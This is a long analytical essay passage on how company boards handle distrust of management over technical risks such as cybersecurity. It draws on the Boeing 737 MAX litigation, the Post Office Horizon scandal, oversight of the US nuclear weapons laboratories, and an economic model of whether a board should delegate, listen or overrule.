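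Surveys seldom separate directors' distrust of what they are told from doubts about the value of security or about their own understanding. In *Cybersecurity's Trust Deficit*, published by SecurityInfoWatch, Tim Burke, who runs an IT services company, cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 90 per cent of non-executive directors lacked confidence in the value of cybersecurity. Burke interprets this as distrust of the information directors receive. Some directors may distrust it, but a director can believe every word of a security report and still doubt that the spending buys much protection. The figure is also compatible with NACD's finding that most directors consider their own understanding adequate, since directors can be confident in their understanding and still doubt the value of what they are funding.

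Burke also cites a 2025 report by the security vendor Proofpoint, in which the share of CISOs who felt aligned with their boards on cyber risk fell from 84 to 64 per cent in a year. He treats the fall as a sign of trouble, which it might be, but the share would also fall if boards had started asking harder questions.

His argument is most useful on measurement. He thinks simple scores and colour-coded charts make an uncertain risk look exact, and that experienced directors instinctively distrust them. He advises CISOs to separate what they know from what they estimate and to say where they are relying on judgment. He offers no evidence that this makes directors trust CISOs more, though it would at least show a director which part of a figure is a guess. The advice helps less when directors doubt a manager's candour, because a manager can admit several small uncertainties and keep quiet about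 a large one.

### What sets off doubt

Directors who can't check the substance of a report have to rely on other signs. They become suspicious after an incident, or when two sources contradict each other, managers disclose a fact late, or an executive seems unsure. These signs are useful evidence, but they can also lead a board to distrust sound managers or keep trusting poor ones.

How much an incident should count against management depends on how often incidents happen to well-run companies. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 companies manage their security badly, and each of these has a 15 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. The other 80 manage it well and each have a 5 per cent chance. In an average year, the badly run companies suffer three breaches and the well-run ones four. If a director knows only that her company has just had a breach, she should raise her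 estimate of the chance that it is badly run from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent, because three of the seven breaches happen at badly run companies. That is ample reason to investigate, but it is still more likely than not that the managers were doing their job properly.

A year without a breach should change her mind much less. Of the 93 companies that had no breach, 17 are badly run, so her estimate should fall from 20 to about 18 per cent. Even five years without a breach would lower it only to about 12.5 per cent. Boards that relax after a few such years are giving them too much weight.

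By the same arithmetic, an accident should raise more suspicion the rarer it is where people have done their work well. Breaches are common even at careful companies, but a new model of airliner should almost never crash, so a crash deserves a much stronger reaction.

When sources contradict each other, a non-expert director will be tempted to decide by their standing, which favors a chief executive she has known for years over a reporter, a junior engineer or an angry customer. The critic often has an obvious personal interest, but management has an interest too. A director who discounts a customer's word because the customer wants compensation should also discount a manager's word, because the manager wants to keep his job.

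Agreement between sources can be just as misleading. At the drug wholesaler, the CISO, her superior and an outside consultant may all tell the board that the programme is on track. If all three relied on the register that left out the 37 sites, their reports share the same omission and don't independently confirm each other.

Late disclosure looks like concealment and sometimes is, but it can also mean that people took time to establish the facts. If the engineer's manager had waited until somebody had examined all 40 sites, he would have told the board later but given it more information. A board that punishes every delay will get a stream of unchecked alarms, which it is badly equipped to sort. Prompt disclosure can also mislead, because a manager who quickly admits small faults earns a reputation for openness that may protect him when he hides a serious one. Directors can at least ask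 who knew what on which date and check the answers against the emails.

Manner is probably the least reliable of these signs. An engineer who tells directors that she has examined three sites and can't speak for the rest will sound less sure than an executive who quotes a figure of 94 per cent, but she is giving them information they need. Specialists who know the limits of their evidence tend to qualify what they say, and directors who can't follow the qualifications may mistake them for weakness, which works in favour of a smoother executive.

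### Boeing before and after the first crash

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Regulators grounded the fleet only after the second crash, and Boeing said the grounding caused more than $20 billion in economic harm.

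Two public pension funds, one for New York State employees and one for Colorado's firefighters and police officers, led a suit against the directors on the company's behalf. Their two claims followed the two branches of the *Caremark* test. The funds alleged that the board had completely failed to establish a reporting system for aircraft safety before the Lion Air crash, and that it had knowingly ignored a red flag afterward.

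In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed, but not the one against Boeing's officers. Like the ruling in *Marchand*, her opinion came before any trial and took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, though the directors disputed them. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors described the ruling as based on a "partial record" and said they were confident in what the full record would show.

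The funds' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, summarised the ruling at a February 2022 hearing, according to the transcript in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2022). The judge had found it reasonable to infer that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, and had found direct support in the board's own words, as the complaint presented them. She had also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that the board knew or should have known that its response to the Lion Air crash fell short.

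According to the funds, no system had brought the directors information about safety before the crash in October 2018, so they had little to set against management's general assurance that Boeing built safe aircraft. The crash gave them evidence management could not withhold or edit. But a director without aeronautical training still had to rely on someone else to tell her whether the design, the maintenance or the pilots were at fault.

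A director could have held all three doubts at that point. Managers might have known about a defect and kept it from the board. They might have misunderstood how the software would behave in a real cockpit. And after only one crash of a new model, nobody could estimate the chance of another very precisely. A board that asked only whether the chief executive was being honest would not have examined the other two doubts.

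Friedlander told the court that the claim about the period before the Lion Air crash would have been "very difficult" to prove. The funds would have had to show that directors acted in bad faith in failing to set up safety oversight, and that proper oversight would have worked early enough to stop Boeing building or selling the aircraft with the defect. He considered the later claim stronger. It required the funds to prove that, after the crash, one or more directors should have recognised the need for closer oversight and for grounding and repairing the fleet.

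Success on the later claim would have been worth less, because grounding the aircraft in late 2018 would also have been very expensive. The directors would have been responsible only for the extra harm, such as the liability for the deaths at Ethiopian Airlines and part of the cost of a grounding that lasted longer than necessary. Friedlander had reason to stress the weaknesses of his case, because he was defending a settlement that another shareholder opposed. But it is hard to prove what a reporting system that never existed would have revealed.

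The expense also shows why directors hesitate to act on a doubt they can't resolve. Grounding the fleet would certainly have caused a very large loss, and they could not assess the danger of letting it keep flying. But they could have doubted management without grounding the fleet. They could first have asked what Boeing's engineers knew about the cause and who outside the company agreed with them.

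The parties negotiated the money in the settlement separately from the changes to how Boeing oversees safety. Kevin Lindahl, who runs the Colorado fund, listed three changes: mandatory safety reporting, more attention to safety metrics, and an ombudsman programme. Mandatory reporting answers the complaint that safety information had no set route to the directors. The metrics will help only if they measure the right things. An ombudsman takes employees' concerns outside the normal chain of command, which helps a board that doubts its managers' candour.

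Insurers funded the Boeing settlement. The company's policies provided $550 million of cover for claims against directors and officers, though $280 million of that also insured the company. Friedlander said the cover exceeded the personal wealth of the most likely defendants, and that demanding even a symbolic sum from an individual director would not have suited a settlement funded by insurers. The prospect of paying damages therefore gives a director little reason to press an awkward doubt, although the prospect of being named in such a suit for two years may be a stronger reason.

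Friedlander expected that, without a settlement, Boeing's board would appoint a special litigation committee, a group of directors who investigate a suit and decide what the company should do about it. He didn't think Boeing was eager to do so, since an investigation might have turned up more facts in the funds' favour. The parties settled before a committee or a trial could test the two accounts of what the directors had known.

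### The Post Office and the people it accused

At the British Post Office, management's critics were people the organisation suspected of theft. Its branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, and faults in the software made money appear to be missing. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that more than 700 branch managers received criminal convictions between 1999 and 2015. Some went to prison, and others lost everything they had.

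A shortfall in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could mean that someone at the branch had taken or mislaid the money, or that the software was wrong. Branch managers who blamed the software were easy to dismiss because a thief would say the same thing. But Post Office staff had their own reasons to defend Horizon, since the Post Office relied on it for its accounts.

Each conviction could also make the next accusation look sounder than it was. To the extent that the courts had relied on Horizon's figures, the convictions were not independent evidence that Horizon worked, but an executive who saw courts keep convicting branch managers might reasonably have thought they were.

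Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into the Post Office scandal. The first volume of his report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to the victims and the attempts to compensate them. He was satisfied that a number of senior and less senior employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original version of Horizon could make errors (quoted by The Post Office Project, a website on the scandal). Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", he said (quoted in The Independent, *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*).

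His wording covers two of the three doubts. Employees who knew about the errors and defended the data anyway were not candid. Those who should have known but didn't had failed at their jobs, yet they could have sincerely assured a director that the system was sound. A director looking only for signs of dishonesty would have found none in them. However, the finding concerns employees and does not establish what any of them told the board.

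Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and had "no sense there was any conspiracy at all", though she also admitted mistakes. She has an interest in how the inquiry judges her. Even if her account is accurate, it leaves out that when a branch manager disputed Horizon's figures, trusting the colleagues who defended Horizon meant disbelieving the branch manager.

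Only Volume 1 of the inquiry's report had appeared by autumn 2026, and official conclusions about who was at fault are still to come. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July that he was "still some months away" from finishing the other five volumes, which cover the period from Horizon's beginnings to 2026. He will publish them together because he considers the events in Volumes 2 to 5 inseparable. He must first warn the people and institutions he intends to criticise and consider their replies, and he may then soften or withdraw a criticism.

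The criminal investigation will take longer. Rowe reports that police are concentrating on 15 suspects out of more than 50 people of interest, and have interviewed 12 of the 15 under caution. Their commander had earlier estimated that the files would be ready for charging decisions in late 2027 or early 2028 if he had 210 investigators, but he had 135.

### Hearing nothing and disbelieving the messenger

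As the pension funds portrayed them, Boeing's directors did not doubt management before the first crash. Little information reached them that could have made them do so. The Post Office was sceptical of the wrong people. It had hundreds of people with first-hand experience of Horizon's shortfalls, and it treated many of them as criminals.

A board that isn't hearing bad news needs a channel for it. A channel won't be enough for a board that hears the critics but thinks they are lying, because it will only bring more testimony that the board doesn't believe. That board needs evidence that doesn't depend on either side's word.

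Most of what the two sides say in such a dispute is useless as evidence. A branch manager would deny theft whether or not he had stolen, and an executive would defend the software just as firmly whether or not he had checked it. A fact that one explanation can account for and the other can't easily is more useful. A large branch network will always have some thieves, so a count of shortfalls proves little. A sharp rise in shortfalls just after branches switched to new software would be much harder to attribute to theft, and a director can ask whether this happened without knowing anything about programming.

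Directors may also move from one condition to the other without noticing. An accident or a press report brings them an account that contradicts management's, they ask management about it, and management explains why it is wrong. The directors have followed up on the warning, as a conscientious board should, but they have let one party to the dispute decide it. The minutes will often show which condition a board was in. If the critics' account never appears, the directors probably didn't hear it, and if it appears only alongside management's rebuttal, they heard it but asked nobody else.

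## How distrust turns into micromanagement

Directors who no longer believe their managers and can't check the technical work themselves can still give orders about it. This becomes micromanagement when the board takes over detailed decisions that belong to management. Disengagement, though it looks like the opposite, can come from the same inability to judge whether a danger is under control.

Suppose the directors of the hypothetical drug wholesaler learn that nobody has checked 37 of its 40 sites for shared backup passwords, and that the CISO's figure of 94 per cent hid this. They stop trusting her but still can't tell whether the network is safe, so they demand something they can check, a completed form for every finding. They also require the committee chair's signature before anyone closes a finding, and ask for monthly reports instead of quarterly ones.

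The CISO's staff write the forms instead of visiting sites. Engineers learn that reporting an awkward finding brings weeks of correspondence, so they report the ones that are easy to close. After a year the directors have 240 signed forms, but they know less about the backups than one engineer could have told them after a week of checking. When the next fault is found, the directors take it as proof that they were right to be suspicious and require another signature.

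Researchers have seldom studied boards that are both non-expert and distrustful, and nobody seems to have followed one as it moved from distrust to micromanagement. The claim that one causes the other is therefore partly an inference from evidence about a government agency, statistics on boards in general, and experiments with students.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at three laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The government owns the laboratories and contractors run them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, supervises the contractors from Washington and through federal offices at the sites.

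Intrusive oversight grew out of security and safety concerns at one laboratory, according to Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality of Science*. The fullest account is the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The study found that the loss of trust was most prominent at Los Alamos, where past failures had drawn national criticism, but had also spread to Livermore and Sandia.

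The study committee divided trust into believing in another party's character and ability, and being able to depend on that party to keep its promises. It thought that NNSA, the laboratories' managers and their scientists would not say they trusted one another in either sense. The committee based this judgment on many discussions, not on a survey.

NNSA knew far more about the laboratories' work than most boards know about cybersecurity. Many of its officials were experienced scientists, though their headquarters jobs kept them away from daily research. But the agency had staffed its offices at Los Alamos and Livermore largely to monitor compliance with operating rules. Officials in such offices can check whether a scientist followed a procedure much more easily than they can judge the quality of her research.

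The contracts encouraged the same emphasis. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly 30 per cent of the contractor's fee was fixed and the rest depended on a yearly evaluation. Only 6 to 10 per cent of the variable part depended directly on the quality of science and engineering. At Los Alamos in the 2010 fiscal year, that was about $3 million to $5 million out of just over $54 million. Safety, security, administration and other operational goals counted for more. The National Research Council warned that where trust had broken down, managers might focus almost entirely on whatever earned most of the fee.

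A senior employee at Los Alamos told the committee that taking a laptop home to work required three or four signatures and a half-page justification. Attending a meeting of nuclear physicists required five signatures. A Livermore employee of more than 30 years estimated that efficiency had at least halved in two decades, and admitted to turning down difficult research because of the administrative requirements. People who dislike being supervised tend to exaggerate the harm it does, so the estimate proves little. The admission is better evidence because the employee gained nothing by making it.

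Staff and some managers at all three laboratories also said that purchasing rules, safety checks and certifications had made experiments harder to carry out and therefore less common. Because the country no longer tests its weapons by exploding them, it relies heavily on computer simulations, which scientists have to check against experiments. Rules meant to reduce one set of risks may thus have left the government with weaker evidence about whether its weapons would work.

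However, the laboratories probably imposed some of the burdensome procedures on themselves. Neither staff nor managers could tell the committee where the worst ones came from, and the committee found no sign that the contracts required them. A senior Sandia employee suggested that caution builds up where there are many layers of rules and little trust about who will take on a risk. Managers under a suspicious overseer may add a signature that nobody asked for, to protect themselves if something goes wrong.

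### Counting the audits

In 2014 a congressional advisory panel led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, reached similar conclusions about the whole nuclear weapons enterprise. It called NNSA's approach transactional oversight, in which federal staff check or approve individual activities instead of judging overall performance. The panel found this "expensive and counterproductive", as quoted in the National Academies' *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2017). It also thought excessive inspections and audits might make safety and security worse.

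The panel couldn't say how much of this checking went on, because nobody kept consistent records. Sites needed approval for travel, conferences and subcontracts, among other things, and the rules varied from site to site. The National Academies later heard that the laboratories typically hosted "hundreds" of reviews a year. Cohon, Glauthier and colleagues (2015) reported in *Interim Report* that in the 2014 fiscal year the Energy Department individually reviewed 1,662 exploratory research projects that the directors of its 17 laboratories had chosen to fund.

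A statute required those 1,662 reviews, so they can't be evidence that officials distrusted the scientists, though they may reflect Congress's distrust. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 13* quotes Mies giving another explanation at a 2014 hearing, where he blamed unclear accountability for risk and a fee structure that "invites" detailed checking. Officials who don't know which risks they will answer for have reason to check everything, even if they trust the people doing the work. In *Prepared Statement* (2016), Mies told Congress that the performance fees had diverted "substantial energy and resources" from the laboratories' work, and recommended fixed fees instead.

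The best figures on the burden of oversight come from the Kansas City Plant in Missouri, which makes non-nuclear parts for weapons. From 2007, NNSA let the plant's contractor monitor its own lower-risk activities, and federal staff checked the contractor's monitoring system instead of each activity. The site cut its operating requirements from 160 to 71. A joint board of federal and contractor staff also screened new directives, and by 2014 it had rejected 235 of 370.

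First-year savings were nearly $14 million, about 3 per cent of the site's budget, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The site itself had commissioned the estimate, and nobody repeated it in later years. Even if it is accurate, 3 per cent is much less than the Livermore employee's talk of halved efficiency would suggest. But a factory that makes parts to a specification probably loses less to paperwork than a research laboratory does, and the estimate leaves out experiments that nobody attempted.

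### What later reviews found

The reforms that followed had mixed results. Several senior NNSA officials told the National Academies that unauthorised data requests had fallen noticeably after a memo in August 2016 set limits on them. The laboratories' directors had not yet noticed a fall in audits, inspections and data requests, and said that the number of audits was flat or rising. Both accounts could be true, because NNSA has no power over audits by GAO or the Energy Department's inspector general. The National Academies' review was based on a few conversations and drew no firm conclusions.

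By 2018 the National Academies saw better relations at the sites they visited. They partly credited a change that had NNSA's field office managers report directly to the head of the agency. But staff still described frustrations like those the Augustine–Mies panel had found. In 2022 NNSA proposed another 15 reforms, according to ExecutiveGov (2025).

All of these complaints had been made before. Mies's panel followed about 50 earlier studies, and Cohon and colleagues found the same criticisms recurring over 40 years. The National Research Council considered mistrust "a highly stable phenomenon" that could last for decades, and expected an attempt to repair everything quickly to fail.

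### How a board differs from an agency

NNSA has officials at its sites every day, but a company's outside directors work part-time and could not review 1,662 projects. A board that micromanages is more likely to interfere in the few decisions it happens to notice, such as a choice of supplier or the wording of a report. That wastes less of managers' time than the laboratories' system did, but it uses the board's limited attention on decisions picked largely by chance.

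The agency also answers to Congress and several auditors, who can blame it for a failure. Some of its checks come from laws it can't change, whereas a board can drop most of its own demands at the next meeting. A board can still impose a lasting burden if it assigns the checking to internal auditors or consultants, who, unlike board members, work full time.

The effect of the fees probably carries over best. If the wholesaler's board ties the CISO's bonus to the number of findings closed on time, she will have the same reason as the Los Alamos contractor to focus on what the overseer counts. This can happen wherever a measure is easier to improve than the thing it stands for, even without a large federal staff.

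### Monitoring and motivation

Evidence on company boards suggests that closer monitoring has benefits and costs. In *The costs of intense board monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) classed a board as monitoring intensely when most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three principal monitoring committees. These boards were more likely to make the chief executive's job depend on the company's results, and they allowed less excess pay and less manipulation of reported profits.

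The same companies got weaker strategic advice from their directors, and their managers focused more on the short term. They also made worse acquisitions and innovated less, according to *The costs of intense board monitoring*, whose results for company value suggest that the harm outweighed the benefits. The pattern could affect many companies, because the share of independent directors serving on several committees rose from 48 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2011, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*.

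Committee seats are a poor measure of distrust, though, because a director can sit on two committees, think highly of management and never interfere. An earlier version of the paper, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009), had the subtitle "The Costs of Overburdened Independent Directors", which suggests the simpler explanation that directors who spend their hours on audits and pay have fewer left for advice. The improvements also came in pay, profits and the chief executive's results, which directors can compare with accepted benchmarks, so a non-expert board can't count on the same improvement when it monitors a technical risk more intensely.

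Managers may also work less willingly for an overseer who controls them. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They gave one participant, the agent, 120 points and let him pass any number of them to a second participant, the principal, who received double the number passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave him free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. An agent who cared only about money would pass as little as he could, so a principal would always gain by imposing the minimum.

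Most agents instead passed less when the principal imposed a minimum. In the version with a minimum of 10, they passed about 23 points on average when the principal left them free to choose and about 17.5 when he imposed the minimum. Some would have been generous to a principal who trusted them, but kept more for themselves once he showed that he didn't.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. Agents still reacted against control, but usually not enough to cancel what the principal gained by imposing a minimum. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011) found that the reaction disappeared when the control was not aimed at one particular agent, or when it also protected the agent's own points. By analogy, a CISO might resent an outside review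 less if the board ordered one for every department.

These games differ from a boardroom because the principal sees exactly how many points he receives, whereas a director often can't tell whether a CISO has worked well. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about resentment, but they don't test whether control leaves an overseer less informed. The laboratories provide better evidence on that point, though most of it comes from the people being supervised.

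### When directors take command

A crisis gives directors a strong reason to step in. In Opdenbusch and colleagues' British interviews on cybersecurity, one outside director said that board members like to "take command" after a disaster but are the wrong people to do so. The director thought they should receive information, but "they shouldn't be flying the plane". An executive wanted the board to give managers time and to shield the chief executive from politicians and reporters. Otherwise the chief executive may spend the day explaining the incident instead of handling it. Five other interviewees brought up the 2015 data breach at the telecoms company TalkTalk without prompting.

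Distrust may have little to do with micromanagement. Opdenbusch and colleagues point out that boards consist largely of current and former executives, who are used to running things. A director who managed a factory through a fire 20 years ago may take over out of habit, even while trusting the CISO completely. Executives have an interest in keeping the board out of their way, but one executive and one CISO wished boards would play a more direct part in leadership, mainly by enforcing security policies.

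Some boards rehearse their response to a cyberattack. An executive described a board that brought in an outside firm and the National Cyber Security Centre for such an exercise, and thought the board had "benefitted immensely". During a rehearsal, directors can find out which decisions managers will bring to them, and can agree to leave the rest to managers. Seeing managers at work may also settle some doubts about their competence before a real attack.

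### After a serious failure

The case for closer control is strongest where managers have already failed to supervise themselves. In July 2012, three trespassers got into a protected area at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, beside one of the country's most important weapons facilities. Staff had not maintained critical security equipment and did not respond properly to alarms. The Energy Department's inspector general found that neither the contractor nor its federal overseers had identified and corrected early signs of these problems. GAO reported that reviews of the breach listed overreliance on the contractor's self-assessments as a contributing factor.

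After the breach, NNSA reconsidered some elements of the Kansas City reforms that it had been extending to its other sites. Control had been unusually easy to relax at Kansas City because its work resembled commercial manufacturing, it handled little that was dangerous, and its contractor and federal staff already got on well. Even there, the reforms were meant to free federal staff to concentrate on high-risk activities, but an internal Energy Department review in 2008 found that the Kansas City office had not completed a significant share of its planned security reviews because it was short of staff.

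Cost is another argument for checking. POGO's *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* reported that when a commission on the laboratories asked for more trust, Senator Dianne Feinstein objected that NNSA had underestimated costs by billions of dollars. GAO has also warned that less independent oversight of the Energy Department's large projects could delay the discovery of problems, according to Legis1.

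The critics of micromanagement accept part of this. The National Research Council considered checklists valuable for dangerous tasks and objected to them mainly in creative research. In its *Final Report* (2015), the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories said the department should base its assessments on risk and accept ordinary legal and industry standards where work was unclassified and not especially hazardous.

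A board can be right to take a detailed decision away from managers after a serious failure, because the managers' assurances were part of what failed. If an attacker deleted the wholesaler's backups, its directors might forbid any site to reconnect to the network without their approval. They could approve each site only once an outside engineer had confirmed that its backups had separate passwords, and return the decision to management when all 40 sites had passed. Without such an end point, an emergency measure can easily stay in place after everyone has forgotten why it was introduced.

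### Telling close questioning from micromanagement

Who makes the decision after a discussion is a better sign of micromanagement than how many questions the board asks. A director can press a CISO for an hour about the backups, asking who tested them and what went wrong, and still leave her to choose the backup software and answer for the result. Another director can ask nothing yet take decisions from her by insisting on signing every purchase order. If the directors choose the backup software themselves, they have taken over her job, and she can blame them when it fails.

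A board should also be able to say what answer would satisfy it. If it asks for evidence that someone outside the CISO's team has restored a site from its backups, she can settle the request by producing the test results or admitting that nobody has done the test. If the directors ask for more detail at every meeting, whatever she brings, they probably don't believe her and haven't decided what to do about it. In that case, they would do better to send someone else to check.

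Nobody has tested how reliably such signs identify micromanagement, but some of them are easy to check. Once a year the directors could ask for a list of every report and approval they require, with the date they first asked for it and the last decision it affected. They could also ask the engineers how much of their week they spend preparing material for the board, and ask themselves what they have learned about the risk in the past year. If the wholesaler's directors have 240 signed forms and still can't say how many of the 40 sites anyone has tested, they should drop the forms and have someone test the sites.

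## When a doubtful board should defer, overrule or seek its own information

The wholesaler's board can respond to its doubts by having someone test the sites, leaving the decision to management or making the decision itself. The best choice depends on how much more management knows than the board and how far their aims differ. Economists have a simple model for weighing these two factors. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased expert will tell the person who decides. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared listening to the expert with letting the expert decide.

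### Choosing a day for the shutdown

Suppose the wholesaler has to shut down its network for a weekend to give its backup servers their own passwords. If it does this too early, staff won't be ready and pharmacies will miss deliveries. If it waits too long, the backups stay exposed. The best day is within the next 100 days, but the directors have no idea which day it is. Management knows, but it expects the shutdown to hurt sales, so it would like to do it somewhat later than that.

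The best day is θ, a number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 100 days. Every value is equally likely. Management wants θ + b, where b is its bias, and for now we assume both sides know b. The board's loss is the squared distance between the chosen day and θ, so missing by 20 days is four times as bad as missing by 10.

A board that overrules management without information should pick day 50. Its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083, which is the variance of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The square root of that loss gives a typical error of about 29 days.

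If the board delegates, management always picks θ + b and the loss is b². With a bias of ten days (b = 0.1), management is always late, but only by ten days, and the loss is 0.010.

The board can also ask management for the best day and then decide for itself, but this compromise works less well than one might expect.

### Why reports turn vague

No exact date from management can be credible, because management always gains by naming a later one. If the board believed any date it heard, a manager who knew that day 30 was best would say day 40. If the board learned to subtract ten days, he would say day 50.

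A vaguer report can be credible. With a bias of ten days, management can truthfully tell the board whether the best day falls before or after day 30. The board then picks the midpoint of the period, which is day 15 if told "before" and day 65 if told "after". If management knows that day 20 is best, it wants day 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie. If day 30 is best, it wants day 40, which is halfway between the board's two choices, so it has no preference between the two reports.

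That condition determines how much management can say. The manager at a dividing line is indifferent only if the later period is longer than the earlier one by four times the bias. Here the periods last 30 and 70 days. With three periods, the second would have to be 40 days longer than the first and the third 80 days longer than the first, so the total would exceed 100 days. In general, management can distinguish N periods only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the full derivation.

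Within a period of length L, the board's average loss is L²/12. Averaged over all N periods, the loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. The first term is what the loss would be if the periods were equally long, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. With b = 0.1 and two periods, the total is 0.031, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 18 days. This loss is much smaller than the loss from guessing but about three times the loss from delegating.

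In this model, delegation is the better choice whenever reports carry any information. With two or more periods, the second term alone is at least b², which is the entire loss from delegation. Dessein's general result is similarly that the decision-maker should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty.

| Management's bias | Overrule without information | Decide on management's report | Delegate | Delegate with a latest date |
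|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 10 days | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 20 days | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 30 days | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 40 days | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Once the bias reaches 25 days, management can't credibly distinguish even two periods, so its reports are worthless. Delegation is still better than guessing until the bias reaches about 29 days. At 30 days it is slightly worse than guessing, and at 40 its loss is nearly twice as large.

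The last column of the table shows a compromise that Jain and Roy take from earlier work on delegation. The board lets management choose any day up to a limit, and the best limit is 1 − b. With a bias of 30 days, the board forbids any date after day 70, and its loss falls from 0.090 to 0.054, well below the loss from guessing. The deadline limits how far management can err in the direction the board fears, and otherwise lets it use what it knows. The board needs a rough idea of management's bias to set the deadline, but doesn't have to judge which day is best.

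### Proposals, promises and go-betweens

Boards vote on a single proposal, as in the Israeli minutes, more often than they choose a number. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014) analysed decisions of this kind in which the adviser is biased towards acceptance. If the bias is small, the decision-maker does best to follow the recommendation, which has the same result as delegating the decision. If the bias is large and she would have rejected the project without advice, she should ignore the advice and reject it. But if she was inclined to accept, she should always follow advice to reject, because it goes against the adviser's bias. Directors should therefore take a keen manager's warning about his own project very seriously.

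Garfagnini and colleagues found that a board with its own information does better by keeping the final decision than by delegating it or requiring both sides to agree, provided its evidence is independent of management's. The board can then follow management's recommendation when its own evidence is middling and override it when that evidence is strongly good or bad.

Delegation also requires the board to keep its word. Suppose the directors promise to accept management's date, knowing it will be ten days late. When management names day 40, the directors can work out that day 30 is best and will be tempted to order that instead. Management will expect this and name a later date next time, so the board will be back to vague reports. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007) shows in *Delegation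 versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* that this result fails in another plausible version of the problem. In any case, a company's board can't give up its veto, because it remains legally responsible for the business.

A neutral go-between can help when management's direct reports have become worthless. Management tells the go-between the best day in confidence, and the go-between recommends a date that the board is free to reject. With a bias of 30 days, the best possible mediation modestly reduces the loss, from 0.083 for guessing to 0.070, according to Jain and Roy's formulas. The go-between must have no stake in the outcome. The loss is lower, at 0.054, if the board can instead commit to a latest date.

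### What people do with the choice

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment in which one participant played a manager choosing among three projects and another a worker who alone knew which of four situations they were in. Both wanted the same project in three of the situations and opposite projects in the fourth. The manager could either ask the worker for a message and then decide, or let the worker choose, with the option of ruling out some projects. The researchers varied how likely the conflict was.

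Managers often kept the decision, with no clear relation to how likely the conflict was. Those who delegated ruled out more projects when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. Workers almost always told the truth when interests were aligned and distorted their messages when they weren't, so the messages were more informative than the simplest predictions allowed. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a few trusting managers may be enough to make honesty worthwhile for calculating workers too. The table's losses from deciding on management's report may therefore be somewhat too high. But a CISO, unlike the laboratory participants, has a career and reputation to protect.

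Reports can also be less useful than the table suggests. The figures apply when the adviser and the board settle on the most informative way of communicating available to them, but they may not settle on any. *Optimally Biased Expertise*, a 2022 paper on choosing biased advisers, describes the worst case, in which the adviser learns nothing and recommends at random, and the decision-maker ignores the advice. Neither side can escape this alone, because the adviser has no reason to investigate if nobody reads her reports, and the board has no reason to read them if they are careless. Directors who have stopped believing their CISO could end up in this situation even if she was never very biased.

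### When the board can't tell how biased management is

A doubtful board seldom knows b. Suppose the wholesaler's directors think there is a 70 per cent chance that management's bias is five days and a 30 per cent chance that it is 40. Management with the 40-day bias would delay the shutdown by well over a month to protect its sales figures.

If the board delegates anyway, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.050. If it overrules management without information, its expected loss is still 0.083. The directors would have to put the probability that management is the badly biased kind at just over 51 per cent before guessing became the better choice. Suspicion alone doesn't justify taking over, because the directors still don't know which day is best.

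Uncertainty about the bias weakens the case for delegating over listening. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that Dessein's ranking of delegation above listening can reverse when the decision-maker doesn't know how far the expert's interests diverge from hers. In this example, management with the 40-day bias always reports that the best day is late, while management with the five-day bias reports an early day whenever the best day is in roughly the first 33. The board chooses day 17 after an early report and day 60 after a late one. Its expected loss is about 0.049, almost the same as from delegating.

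Setting a latest date for a shutdown does better than either. If the directors forbid any shutdown after day 78, their expected loss falls to about 0.029. The limit will often constrain badly biased management but seldom mildly biased management, so the board doesn't have to find out how biased its management is or accuse it of bias.

### What an outside estimate is worth
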